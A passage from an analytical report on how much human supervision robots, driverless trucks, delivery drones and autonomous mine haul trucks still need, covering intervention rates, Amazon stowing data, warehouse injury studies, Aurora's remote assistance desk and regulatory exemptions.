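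The robot still doesn't request help with picks that its software wrongly rates as likely to succeed. If the 20 hardest picks all involve a new transparent package and the software rates each at 97%, the arm drops ten of them without asking for help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety research, warns that intervention results depend heavily on calibration (how well stated confidence matches actual success) and on the confidence threshold. It recommends reporting the detector and the calibration data alongside the intervention rate. Without these details, a company could halve its reported requests by lowering the threshold, without improving the robot.

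A robot can also avoid some requests for help by choosing better among the possible picks. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, trained a model on about 275,000 picks from a working Amazon system, of which roughly 92% succeeded. In a smaller set, where the system chose picks at random and more items were partly hidden, about 81% succeeded. Given one successful and one failed pick from the main set, the model rated the successful one higher about 91% of the time, compared with 86% or 87% for an older model that relied on features designed by experts.

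That helps decide which item to try first, but it doesn't make the model's confidence reliable enough to set the threshold for requesting human help. A model could rank every pick correctly and still give 99% confidence to picks that succeed 90% of the time.

### Turning help into training data

Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* describes crew chiefs as "training wheels" for software that is still learning. The crew chiefs' answers are most informative about items that were already difficult for the software. Software that learns only from those answers won't learn from its confident mistakes, because nobody was asked about them. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the outcomes of the robot's picks, whether or not anyone had helped.

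*Mulligan* (2026) tested how well a robot can learn from takeovers. An operator supervised every attempt at three tasks, including threading a nut, and took over when the robot failed. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, and the share of time under human control generally fell from one round of training to the next. The result supports the claim that robots can need help less often with use. But because an operator was always watching, the experiment doesn't show how well the robot would have recognised for itself that it needed help.

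Software can also learn when to request human help. A fixed rule, such as sending an alert when a robot has moved too slowly for a set time, may call a person who can't do much to help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a policy that bases alerts on how much progress usually follows an intervention and how well the robot is doing alone. In simulation and in a study with physical robots, it achieved more progress per alert than a threshold rule and reduced the operators' workload. The robots were exploring unfamiliar spaces, so the benefit for picking is plausible but untested.

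### Amazon's stowing robot

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics engineers, provides the most detailed public record. It describes a robot that puts items into crowded fabric shelves with elastic bands across the front. A person first checks each item, sets aside unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

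| Outcome | All attempts | Item goes into free space | Robot first pushes other items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly stowed | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Not stowed, but the robot keeps the item for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect, such as a dropped or damaged item | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed and these error rates, a robot would drop about ten items an hour and damage one roughly every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues say the system must run without human intervention, but they don't report how often someone had to clear a jam or restart a robot.

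The robot's planning software chooses the item, bin and method predicted to increase the number of items stowed per hour the most. In a trial that randomly assigned arriving shelves to two versions of the software, one that had learned to predict success from experience was about 7% faster than one with fixed rules. But speed is a poor measure of some errors. When the robot placed items in free space, attempts that ended in a defect took 10.2 seconds on average, while those in which it kept the item took 18.2. Judged by speed alone, dropping the item would be better than keeping it. The planner does have separate constraints, such as a rule against putting heavy items high up, and Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to deal with a dropped item, whereas a failed attempt in which the robot keeps the item only loses time.

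In 4.8% of attempts, the robot didn't fully clear the elastic bands aside. It tried to insert the item anyway, because 60% of these attempts succeed and trying adds only one to four seconds. Over 100,000 attempts in total, that policy would produce about 2,900 successful stows and 700 dropped items. If the robot stopped every time it detected the problem, then for each drop it avoided, it would have to retry about four stows that would have succeeded. Hudson and colleagues say that this behaviour needs to change as Amazon adds more robots.

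To collect training data, the engineers also let the robot try riskier stows up to 5% of the time. A failure usually means a lost cycle or a dropped item, so they could take risks that a truck developer could hardly take on a public road.

Human observers are harder to do without than one would expect from the success rate, because the system's item tracking automatically records drops and failed attempts but not damage. Hudson and colleagues say damage has to be very rare for the robot to be commercially viable. Only 0.24% of attempts damaged something, but Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year, and the same rate at that volume would mean about 34 million damaging attempts.

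### Humanoid robots

Humanoids have much shorter records, and most of the figures come from their makers or customers. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit has moved plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO since 2024. In November 2025 Agility said that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, an average of roughly 300 per working day. The robot worked in an area closed to people. Agility doesn't appear to have published the number of interventions per shift, so it is unclear how much help Digit needed.

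CollisionWeek's *BMW Successfully Tests Humanoid Robots at South Carolina Manufacturing Plant* (2024) describes a trial of several weeks at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in which Figure 02, a robot from the Californian company Figure, placed sheet metal parts into fixtures. An 11-month pilot followed, in which two of the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). After the parts were loaded, a conventional robot arm welded them.

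These figures work out at 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The robots ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, but they can't have kept to that schedule for all 11 months, because even a single robot doing so would have run for about 2,300 hours rather than 1,250.

BMW and Figure set goals for cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions, but they don't appear to have released the number of interventions per shift. At 720 parts a shift, even 99% accuracy would leave about seven misplaced parts. If each needed a person, someone would have to step in about every 85 minutes. Factories normally fence off welding equipment, and the companies haven't made clear whether people could enter the robots' working area while the robots were running.

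BMW has since moved to the next model, Figure 03, for a different job. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, the plant's head of logistics says the new robot will do sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. The 1,250 hours are only limited evidence of how well this will work, since both the robot and the task have changed. Mistakes may also take longer to notice, because a part in the wrong order could go undetected until it reaches the wrong car, whereas a badly placed metal sheet may stop the welding machine at once.

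### Injuries among the people who remain

A robot that needs little help may still make work harder for the people beside it. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) examined injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which made employees miss work, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains, which often led to lighter duties instead.

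The effect on total injuries depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a warehouse had four severe and two non-severe injuries per 100 workers, these changes would leave the total almost the same, at 5.9 instead of 6. With three of each, the total would rise from 6 to 7.1.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), a summary of the research, attributes the fall in severe injuries to machines taking over heavy lifting and long walks. Minor injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items as workers elsewhere, and some reported burnout or "zoning out".

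The comparison is observational, so differences between the sites may explain part of the result. Robotic sites may also be more likely to give injured workers light duties instead of time off, which would move some injuries from the severe to the non-severe group without anyone being hurt less. But Burtch and colleagues found evidence that at least part of the increase in minor injuries comes from a faster pace rather than reclassification.

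An earlier count by a coalition of unions seems to contradict the findings of Burtch and colleagues. OnLabor reports that the coalition found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. Both results could be right if the coalition counted injuries that led to light duties as serious, because Burtch and colleagues classed those as non-severe.

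*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, then chair of the Senate HELP Committee, made public Amazon's own research on pace. An internal study, Project Elderwand, looked at workers who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. It concluded that, to protect their backs, they should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. They averaged 2,398 a shift, and some workers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 an hour.

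The study estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. That figure looks too high. It equals the percentage by which picks would fall, as if risk fell in proportion to picks. But the study also estimated that each additional 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the reduction only about 3% to 4%.

Amazon never enforced the limit. In its reply to the committee, Amazon says forced breaks were ineffective in a pilot. But an Amazon witness in a related court case testified that the software could not enforce the limit, so the pilot is probably weak evidence on whether slower picking would prevent injuries.

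Amazon also points out that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. If so, the trend doesn't test whether a faster picking rate injures people. But the committee's figures show that the injury rate rose by 24% between 2017 and 2019, so it fell by only about 10% between 2017 and 2023. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses had 6.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers, compared with 5.4 for large warehouses and 4.8 for all warehouses.

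Amazon has a stronger argument in a Washington State case, where a judge ruled after six weeks of testimony that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision was upheld on appeal. Amazon is also right that 135 interviews can't represent a workforce of more than 800,000, especially since the interviewees came forward with complaints. But the internal studies and injury records don't depend on those interviews.

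The committee also says Amazon monitors workers closely, tracking how many items they handle, how long each task takes and how long they are idle. The company says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves, and that most people meet them. This method could still raise the pace over time, because if robots bring shelves faster and the team picks faster as a result, the expectations rise too.

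### What decides how much supervision remains

Safety seems to determine where a robot may go, and cost how much help it gets. Digit's closed area and Proteus's sensors are meant to protect people. To judge the robots' work, however, BMW and Figure chose cycle time, accuracy and interventions, and Amazon's engineers chose stowing speed, storage density, defects and uninterrupted running.

Whether the stowing robots save labour depends on how long people take to fix their mistakes. One person feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. But the three robots also produce about 38 defects an hour. If each takes someone a minute to fix, the warehouse still stows about 410 items per hour of human work. At 2.8 minutes per defect, the labour saving disappears. This calculation leaves out the price of the robots and the mistakes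 of human stowers, but it shows why Amazon would work on preventing drops before adding many more robots. If it halved the defects, each one could take twice as long to fix without reducing the labour saving.

The same choice can sometimes improve safety and cut costs. If robots filled only the top rows of the shelves, human stowers would no longer need step ladders. Hudson and colleagues estimate that the stowers would also work 4.5% faster.

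But cost can also lead a company to accept a risk that an intervention rate doesn't measure. One current or former employee told the committee that Amazon had released robots into warehouses after they failed tests. This is a single account, and Amazon rejects it along with other "unverified anecdotes". The injury records are firmer evidence of the problem. If a robot needs half as much help and brings items to a picker faster, its intervention rate improves even if the faster pace hurts the picker's back.

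## The record of driverless trucks and delivery drones

Amazon can run a stowing robot that drops ten items an hour, but a truck that made mistakes anywhere near that often could not go on an interstate. Truck developers therefore kept a person at the wheel for years, then removed that person on one route first. Aurora announced most of its steps, so it is the easiest company to follow, although nearly all the figures are its own.

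| Date | Change in the operating domain | Person in the cab | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to April 2025 | Test and customer runs, mostly in Texas | Safety operator, ready to take over | – |
| Spring 2025 | Dallas–Houston by day | Nobody at the wheel; an observer in the back on some trips | 1,200 |
| May 2025 | None | Observer in the driver's seat | 6,000 |
| July 2025 | Night driving | Observer | 20,000 |
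| October 2025 | Fort Worth–El Paso | Observer | 100,000 |
| February 2026 | Phoenix and Laredo; rain, fog and heavy wind | Observer | 250,000 |
| July 2026 | None; new trucks start on Dallas–Houston | Nobody in front in the new trucks; sometimes a roadside helper in the back | 440,000 |
| October 2026 | None announced | As in July | More than 500,000 |

### From safety operator to observer

When Aurora launched its driverless service, it announced that its software had driven three million miles under supervision and delivered more than 10,000 customer loads. It did not say how often the safety operators had taken over, so these figures do not show how much the software still depended on them.

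According to Aurora's safety report, the company adds a road by first having operators drive it by hand to collect data. Engineers then develop and test the software on the situations they expect there. Once the trucks are in service, the software rejects routes outside the approved domain, which it can recognise by features such as road type and speed limit.

Aurora (2025) said in a post two months before the launch that its leaders would make the final decision to launch once the safety case was complete. The company briefed federal and Texas agencies beforehand, but its launch announcement mentions no approval from them. Texas now requires companies to get authorisation before they haul goods without a driver, Financial Express reports. They must also give the emergency services a plan for contacting the support team and moving a stranded truck.

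Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat less than three weeks after the launch, Axios reported in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that Paccar had requested the change because its base truck contained "certain prototype parts". He maintained that the truck was safe with no one in that seat, citing 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements. Aurora still agreed to the request and moved its observer from the back seat to the front.

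The observer's job was to help the truck recover after it pulled over, not to drive. An Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that the truck could pull over in rain because the company had not yet validated its software for those conditions.

If observers never touched the controls of a moving truck, the miles they rode are as good evidence as miles with an empty seat. But Paccar presumably wanted someone in the driver's seat in case a part failed, and most people would grab the wheel if they thought they were about to crash. Aurora could settle this by publishing a log of every time an observer used the controls while a truck was moving.

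An observer aboard can deal with a stranded truck within minutes. Without one, the truck has to wait until it can continue by itself or a roadside crew arrives, so it may spend longer on the shoulder. Removing the observer could therefore increase risk even if that person never supervised the driving.

### Night, weather and longer routes

Aurora validated night driving in its second driverless software release. Aurora (2025) announced the change when it had only three driverless trucks, and said night driving doubled the time each truck could work. The route to El Paso followed in October. It added about 600 miles of highway and two more carriers, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

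The fourth release made the largest change to the operating domain. Aurora (2026) reported that it had run more than four million tests before it approved driverless trips on the route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The 250,000 driverless miles it had completed by January must therefore come mostly from good weather, so they provide little evidence about driving in rain. A company could make its record much more informative by reporting wet miles separately.

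Aurora said the release tripled its network to ten routes. The announcement lists only five pairs of places, so the company apparently counts each direction separately. Fort Worth–Phoenix also seems to combine two other routes, Fort Worth–El Paso and El Paso–Phoenix. The release therefore added less new road than the route count implies, although a longer trip gives a part more time to fail before the next inspection.

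The release also made mapping faster. After one manual drive, software generates much of the map with little or no human help. This saves work but removes a chance for a person to notice errors, such as a misplaced stop line. Aurora still starts with supervised trips at new customer sites. In February, it was making supervised deliveries to a sand mine in west Texas for Detmar Logistics, and Lockridge lists Detmar among the customers that had approved driverless operations by July.

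In the same announcement, Aurora claims a perfect safety record, with no collisions "attributed" to its software. This wording doesn't rule out collisions that Aurora blames on others. Aurora may well be right about who was to blame, but readers can't check without a list of all collisions and the reasoning behind each judgement.

### An empty front seat and a larger fleet

Aurora stopped using an observer when it changed trucks. It had planned to launch its second-generation hardware without an observer between April and June, but did so on 22 July. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora bought the tractors from another manufacturer, International, and had an engineering company, Roush, install the equipment. Aurora was therefore no longer using the Paccar trucks whose prototype parts had led to the request for an observer.

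Changing the hardware and the cab staffing at the same time makes it harder to find the cause if something goes wrong. Aurora limited this problem by starting the new trucks between Dallas and Houston, the route it knew best. If the new sensors had missed debris that the old ones detected, engineers could have compared both sets on the same road.

Before the launch, the safety company Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case and, according to Aurora, found it "well-structured" and "actively maintained". Those findings are useful, particularly after the Nimrod case, but a well-structured safety case can still contain false claims about parts of the truck, such as the brakes.

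Aurora's trucks seem to have driven fewer driverless miles a month after June. The company added about 190,000 miles in the five months to the end of June, or 38,000 a month. It added roughly 60,000 more by 8 October, or 18,000 a month. Both totals are rounded, so the drop could be smaller. A likely reason is that the company had few of the new trucks. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late parts and quality checks had temporarily slowed assembly of these trucks.

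In 2026 CNBC put Aurora's driverless fleet at 20 trucks, compared with a target of 200 by the end of the year. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that on 28 October the company had more than 20 others built and nearly ready, and expected to produce 20 a week from early December. If Aurora started November with 40 trucks and output rose steadily to 20 a week over five weeks, it would add 50 trucks in that time and 80 more in four weeks at the full rate. That would bring the total to 170, so the target is ambitious but not unrealistic.

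Missing the target by a month would not affect safety, but expanding the fleet faster than the remote assistance team might. Aurora has not published how many people work on that team.

### What the remote assistance desk can do

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the fullest public account of the desk. Interiano, who manages Aurora's government relations, wrote it in reply to Senator Markey. The staff work in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. An exchange with a truck goes roughly as follows:

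1. The truck meets something it needs help with, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. A remote assistant looks at the scene and sends information or a suggestion.
3. The truck's software looks for a safe way to follow the suggestion.
4. If it finds one, it acts. If not, it disregards the suggestion.

The staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck. Aurora has given three reasons for ruling out remote driving: a fast connection is hard to maintain everywhere, a remote driver sees and feels less than one in the cab, and people find it hard to stay attentive over long distances. The design also prevents anyone who hacks into the system from driving the truck.

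Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if the link to the remote assistant fails or the assistant doesn't answer, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A truck that needs no help can keep driving. Safety therefore depends partly on the hard shoulder, where the risk of being hit by another vehicle grows the longer a truck waits for a busy assistant.

The software's check also can't catch every wrong suggestion. Suppose a police officer waves at a stopped truck to tell it to wait, but the assistant thinks the wave means "drive along the shoulder". The truck can check that the shoulder is empty, but it requested help because its software couldn't interpret the wave. If the truck then meets an ambulance coming the other way, the wrong advice has contributed to the danger, even though the assistant never touched the controls.

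Markey asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Interiano replied that the staff do not operate the trucks, but he neither listed any such events nor said that none had occurred. He also gave no figures for how often trucks request help, how long they wait or how many each person supports. May Mobility, a developer of driverless shuttles, told the senator that its connection delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds. A vehicle may wait much longer than that for help, because an assistant may need half a minute to understand the scene.

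Aurora has disclosed that its assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. They take breaks away from the desk, can report fatigue without being punished, and work in a room where the company restricts phones and chatter. Long shifts are less worrying for people who answer requests than for those who have to notice faults unprompted. Still, an assistant may make a worse judgement about a difficult request in the eleventh hour of a night shift than in the first. Aurora records every session, so it could compare error rates by hour of the shift and publish the results.

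A bigger fleet could also produce many requests at once. If a crash closes Interstate 45 and ten trucks each need two minutes of one assistant's time, the last truck waits 18 minutes. Aurora can reduce such delays by adding a closed lane to its map and sending the update to every truck, so that an assistant doesn't have to help each one separately. A mistake in the update would also reach every truck, so it is worthwhile to have a second person check it before the company sends it.

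Senator Markey's office argues that a vehicle without a safety driver needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance. The argument is most convincing when applied to the quality of the advice and the time a truck spends waiting.

### Where other companies started

Kodiak, another American developer, began driverless work on private roads. Since late 2024, its trucks have carried sand for Atlas Energy Solutions across the oilfields of the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. The roads are unpaved, dusty and without lane markings, which makes them difficult for the sensors. But the landowner and the companies on site control who drives there, speeds are lower than on an interstate, and a truck that stops in the road mostly delays other sand trucks.

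Kodiak could therefore remove the driver before its software was ready for the highway. But Kodiak learned little from the oilfields about handling cars that merge at 70 miles an hour, so it has had to go through supervised highway driving separately. In September 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking carried Kodiak's announcement that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. In California, where new rules allow tests of heavy driverless trucks, Kodiak still has a safety driver at the wheel.

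Gatik chose short, fixed routes, using smaller trucks to carry goods between warehouses and shops. Its first route without anyone at the wheel, for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2021, was about seven miles long. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than an interstate, but Gatik can learn a route very well by repeating it. A truck making ten trips a day for a year would pass through every junction 3,650 times and cover 25,550 miles. The same distance on Aurora's 1,000-mile route to Phoenix would be only about 25 trips.

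Lower speeds also make it easier to stop. A truck that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and 210 from 65. However, each new shop may add a junction or loading bay to validate, and experience from one street transfers only partly to the next.

Volvo started on the same highway as Aurora, but its role is to build the trucks, with the extra steering and braking systems built in, and to sell the transport through its autonomous division. In May and June 2026 it began services between Aurora's terminals in Dallas and Houston for the logistics company DSV and for AVI-SPL, which supplies audiovisual equipment. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) mentions another service launch in Texas in October.

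Interstates are hard for driverless trucks because of the high speeds, but they have few pedestrians or crossings, and terminals near the highway minimize difficult city driving. Volvo's arrangement also lets the manufacturer help decide when a truck may run with no one in the cab. The Paccar episode suggests that the manufacturer's involvement can work as an independent check, because a brake failure could damage its own reputation.

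### Beacons instead of warning triangles

When a truck pulls over, American rules give its driver ten minutes to warn other motorists by putting out three reflective triangles or at least six flares. A truck with nobody on board cannot do this. On a divided highway, the farthest device goes about 200 feet behind the truck. If the truck has stopped near a bend or the top of a hill, the driver must place a triangle up to 500 feet away so that approaching motorists see it before they see the truck.

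In December 2024 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck regulator, rejected a request from Aurora and Waymo to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The request was broad and also covered "any configuration of similar effectiveness" (FMCSA, 2024). Ten months later the agency allowed a narrower version for three months and then kept renewing it. In October 2026 it granted a five-year exemption, until 7 October 2031, which other companies with driverless trucks can use once they notify the agency.

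FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set detailed conditions for the trial period. The lights had to be amber, at least 100 inches above the ground and connected to more than one power source. Trucks had to stay mainly on interstates and could not carry hazardous materials. A company using the waiver also had these reporting duties:

- It had to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were flashing or should have been.
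- It had to notify the agency within five days if it concluded that the beacons were no longer as safe as the ordinary rules.
- It had to file a report after each term with the number of trucks, their mileage, any malfunctions, and how often, where, why and for how long the beacons were on.

Aurora proposed similar terms for the exemption, but asked for permission to pull double and triple trailers and to use tank vehicles as well.

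The duty to report crashes usefully includes cases where the beacons failed to come on. It doesn't cover near misses, such as a car swerving around the truck, although the truck's cameras could record them at little extra cost. Companies can also ask the agency to keep their reports confidential, which prevents outsiders from checking the results.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises the evidence in Aurora's application. In the first three months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and nobody hit one while its beacons were on. Aurora's driverless totals suggest that fewer than 200,000 of those miles were driverless, so a person was probably aboard for most of them.

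Exposure should be measured in hours of beacon use rather than miles, because the beacons do nothing while a truck is moving. They were on for nearly ten hours in total. By the 3/*n* rule, ten hours without a collision rule out only rates above about one collision every 3 hours and 20 minutes of use, which would be catastrophic. If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year and stopped as often per mile, their beacons would be on for about 800 hours. A year without a collision would then rule out rates above about one every 267 hours, so the reports should become much more informative as the fleet grows.

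The application also relied on two studies from 2022. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out one with Waymo's sponsorship, and Aurora wrote the other. Controlled studies can measure how early people notice each kind of warning, which ten hours on the shoulder can't. But both companies wanted the exemption, so a third, independent study would have given the agency a stronger case.

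The best technical objection, from a public comment that CDLLife quotes, is that a beacon fixed to the truck doesn't extend the warning zone back along the road. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 200 feet in about two seconds and 500 feet in about five. On a straight road, the objection is weak because a bright light high on the cab may be visible from much farther away than a triangle. But if the truck has stopped just beyond the top of a hill, a well-placed triangle could give a driver several seconds more warning than the beacon.

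Aurora replies that triangles blow away or fall over, whereas its beacons worked without a fault. A person placing triangles also has to walk beside fast traffic, and the truck has only its ordinary hazard lights until the triangles are out, which may take ten minutes. These are good points about most stops, but they don't address the objection about hills. The regulator could have addressed it by requiring the software to avoid stopping just past a crest or bend whenever the truck can still drive, but the 2025 waiver contained no such condition.

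The Truck Safety Coalition, which campaigns for crash victims, called the exemption "regulatory malpractice" because so little information supported it. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles and publishes Land Line, complained that the industry fights even minimal transparency. Its members stand to lose work to driverless trucks, but the public record on the beacons does consist largely of Aurora's own summary.

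The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, have raised wider concerns about job losses and weak oversight. The exemption addresses neither. The agency considered only whether beacons would be at least as safe as the existing rules, and concluded that they probably would. The Texas Trucking Association agreed. Ten hours of evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion, and the agency could reasonably have made publication of the companies' reports a condition of the five-year exemption.

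### Delivery drones and the supervision ratio

Truck companies decide for themselves how many vehicles each remote assistant supports, but the FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, allows a pilot to fly only one at a time. It also requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Operators need the FAA's permission to exceed these limits and must explain how they will keep the flights safe.

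The agency has long granted such permission for light shows, in which one pilot may launch hundreds of drones. The drones follow a program that the operator has tested in advance, over an area that the operator keeps clear of people, and the pilot is not expected to steer each drone around other aircraft. The acceptable number of drones per pilot therefore depends on what the pilot has to do.

Deliveries are harder because the drones fly over streets and houses to a different address each time. To deliver customers' parcels beyond the pilot's sight, Zipline and Wing needed air carrier certificates and exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. In September 2023 the FAA let Zipline fly without observers along the route to watch for other aircraft, and Wing obtained similar permission that December. For these approvals, the FAA considers the number of drones per pilot together with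 the company's aircraft, procedures and training, so a ratio it accepts for Zipline may not be safe for a competitor whose drones need more attention.

Average workload is a poor guide to how many drones one pilot should supervise. If a pilot supervises 20 drones and each needs 15 seconds of attention once an hour, the work takes only five minutes. But if a thunderstorm arrives and the pilot has to redirect all 20 one at a time, at 15 seconds each, the last one waits 4 minutes and 45 seconds. A truck can wait that long on the shoulder, but a drone keeps using its battery in worsening weather.

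The drones therefore need to turn back or land by themselves, or the pilot needs a single command that recalls them all. Zipline's aircraft also carry a parachute for when they can't continue flying. An applicant could simulate a storm with the full number of drones in the air and count how many get home without individual help. This would test its proposed ratio of drones to pilots better than months of uneventful flying.

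Other software can take over some of the pilot's work. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, using a shared system to exchange planned routes and avoid conflicts. Pilots at the two companies could hardly coordinate every delivery themselves. A fault in the shared system could affect both fleets at once, so each drone still needs its own way to avoid a collision.

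The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight with a general rule. An executive order in June 2025 called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026, and the FAA published its proposal in August 2025. Until the rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions for these flights.

The proposal would replace the pilot with a "flight coordinator", who monitors largely automated flights and steps in when necessary, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the flights overall. Neither would need an FAA pilot's licence. A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation. A larger operator would need a certificate and face closer oversight.

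The limit of 100 applies to the company's whole fleet and not to each coordinator, so a company could employ ten coordinators or two. The proposal would have the manufacturer establish how many of its aircraft one person can safely handle, instead of setting one supervision ratio for every operator. This makes sense because a single national figure would be too strict for some drones and too lax for others. But the manufacturer also wants to sell drones that need few staff, so the FAA would have to make sure that the tests include storms as well as quiet periods.

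## The record of mines and process plants

A mining company decides who may enter its pit, which roads they use and who gives way, whereas a delivery company has no say over who walks under its drones. This control over the site allowed mines to run trucks without drivers long before anyone tried it on an interstate. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu brought a driverless haulage system to market in 2008, according to Mining Weekly's *Komatsu commissions its 1 000th ultra-class autonomous haul truck*. Its American rival Caterpillar (2026) says that the Australian iron ore company Fortescue became the first to use Caterpillar's system on a commercial scale in 2012.

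Mine operators also write many of their own rules. In Western Australia, where many of these trucks work, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code of practice updated in August 2026, guides operators in drawing up a traffic plan and setting principles for haul road design. Aurora has to use the Texas highways as they are. Kodiak's oilfield trucks run on private roads, which puts them somewhere in between.

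A pit is difficult for sensors, though. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) points out that the retaining walls and the drivable ground are made of the same material, so the road has no distinct edge. A pit could well be harder to navigate by sight alone than a highway with painted lines. Mines get around this by using a surveyed map and satellite positioning to determine where the road is.

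### How a driverless haul truck works

The details differ between suppliers, but a trip usually goes like this:

1. Surveyors map the roads, loading areas and dumps, and the mine marks out an *autonomous operating zone*, the area where machines may run by themselves.
2. Central dispatch software assigns the truck to an excavator and a dump.
3. The truck needs permission to enter each stretch of road, and the software withholds it while another truck has that stretch.
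4. Every crewed vehicle in the zone reports its position. The software keeps an exclusion area around it, and driverless trucks slow down or stop before they enter that area.
5. The excavator's operator, who usually still sits in the cab, marks where the truck should stop and sends it away when it is full.
6. Sensors on the truck look for anything that the map and the tracking have missed, such as a fallen rock.

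Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region. They handle exceptions, such as a truck that has stopped for an object it can't identify.

The first edition of the international standard for these machines, ISO 17757 (*Earth-moving machinery and mining*, 2017), requires a remote control system to have an "all-stop" that halts every machine under the operator's control. If the risk assessment calls for it, people in the pit must also have a device that stops all machines within a certain range. After either kind of stop, no machine may move until an operator intervenes. The supplier should state how long the brakes take to engage, but the clauses on stopping set no maximum. At 40 kilometres an hour a truck covers 11 metres a second, so a two-second delay adds 22 metres to its stopping distance.

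People still do inspections, repairs and road maintenance inside the zone, according to NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from another Australian mining state. The standard therefore requires an "approach mode", in which a machine can't move unless someone aboard intervenes, and recommends a flashing blue light on machines that are running by themselves.

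Because of step 4, a driverless truck needs to recognise much less than it would on a public road. It gives way to a grader because the grader transmits its position, even if the truck's sensors couldn't tell a grader from a heap of ore. A broken transmitter on a crewed vehicle is therefore a serious fault. The NSW Resources Regulator's 2025 fact sheet *Principal hazard* lists five critical controls against collisions in autonomous operation. Two of them, the layout of the mine and the separation of people from machines, don't depend on how well the truck perceives its surroundings.

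### Fleet sizes and safety claims

Caterpillar had 827 driverless haul trucks at work at the end of 2025, up from 690 a year earlier, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). The company wants to triple the 2024 number to about 2,070 by 2030, which would require growth of roughly 20% a year, the same as in 2025.

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026, at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines. The count starts in 2008 and may include trucks since retired, so it isn't comparable with Caterpillar's 827. Komatsu also says more than 500 driverless trucks of one model, the 930E, are at customers' sites today.

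Both makers are moving beyond the huge Australian iron ore mines. Pitts (2026) describes the conversion of a 33-truck fleet at copper producer Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad mine in Arizona. In May 2026 Caterpillar (2026) announced an agreement to automate the trucks at a limestone quarry in Michigan. A small quarry has to spread the cost of a radio network and a control room over fewer trucks, and some quarries also let customers' vehicles in to collect stone.

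Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) claims 8.6 billion tonnes of material hauled "with no reported injuries". At 250 tonnes a load, that would be about 34 million loads. By the 3/*n* rule, zero injuries in that many loads would mean, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about one injury per 11 million loads.

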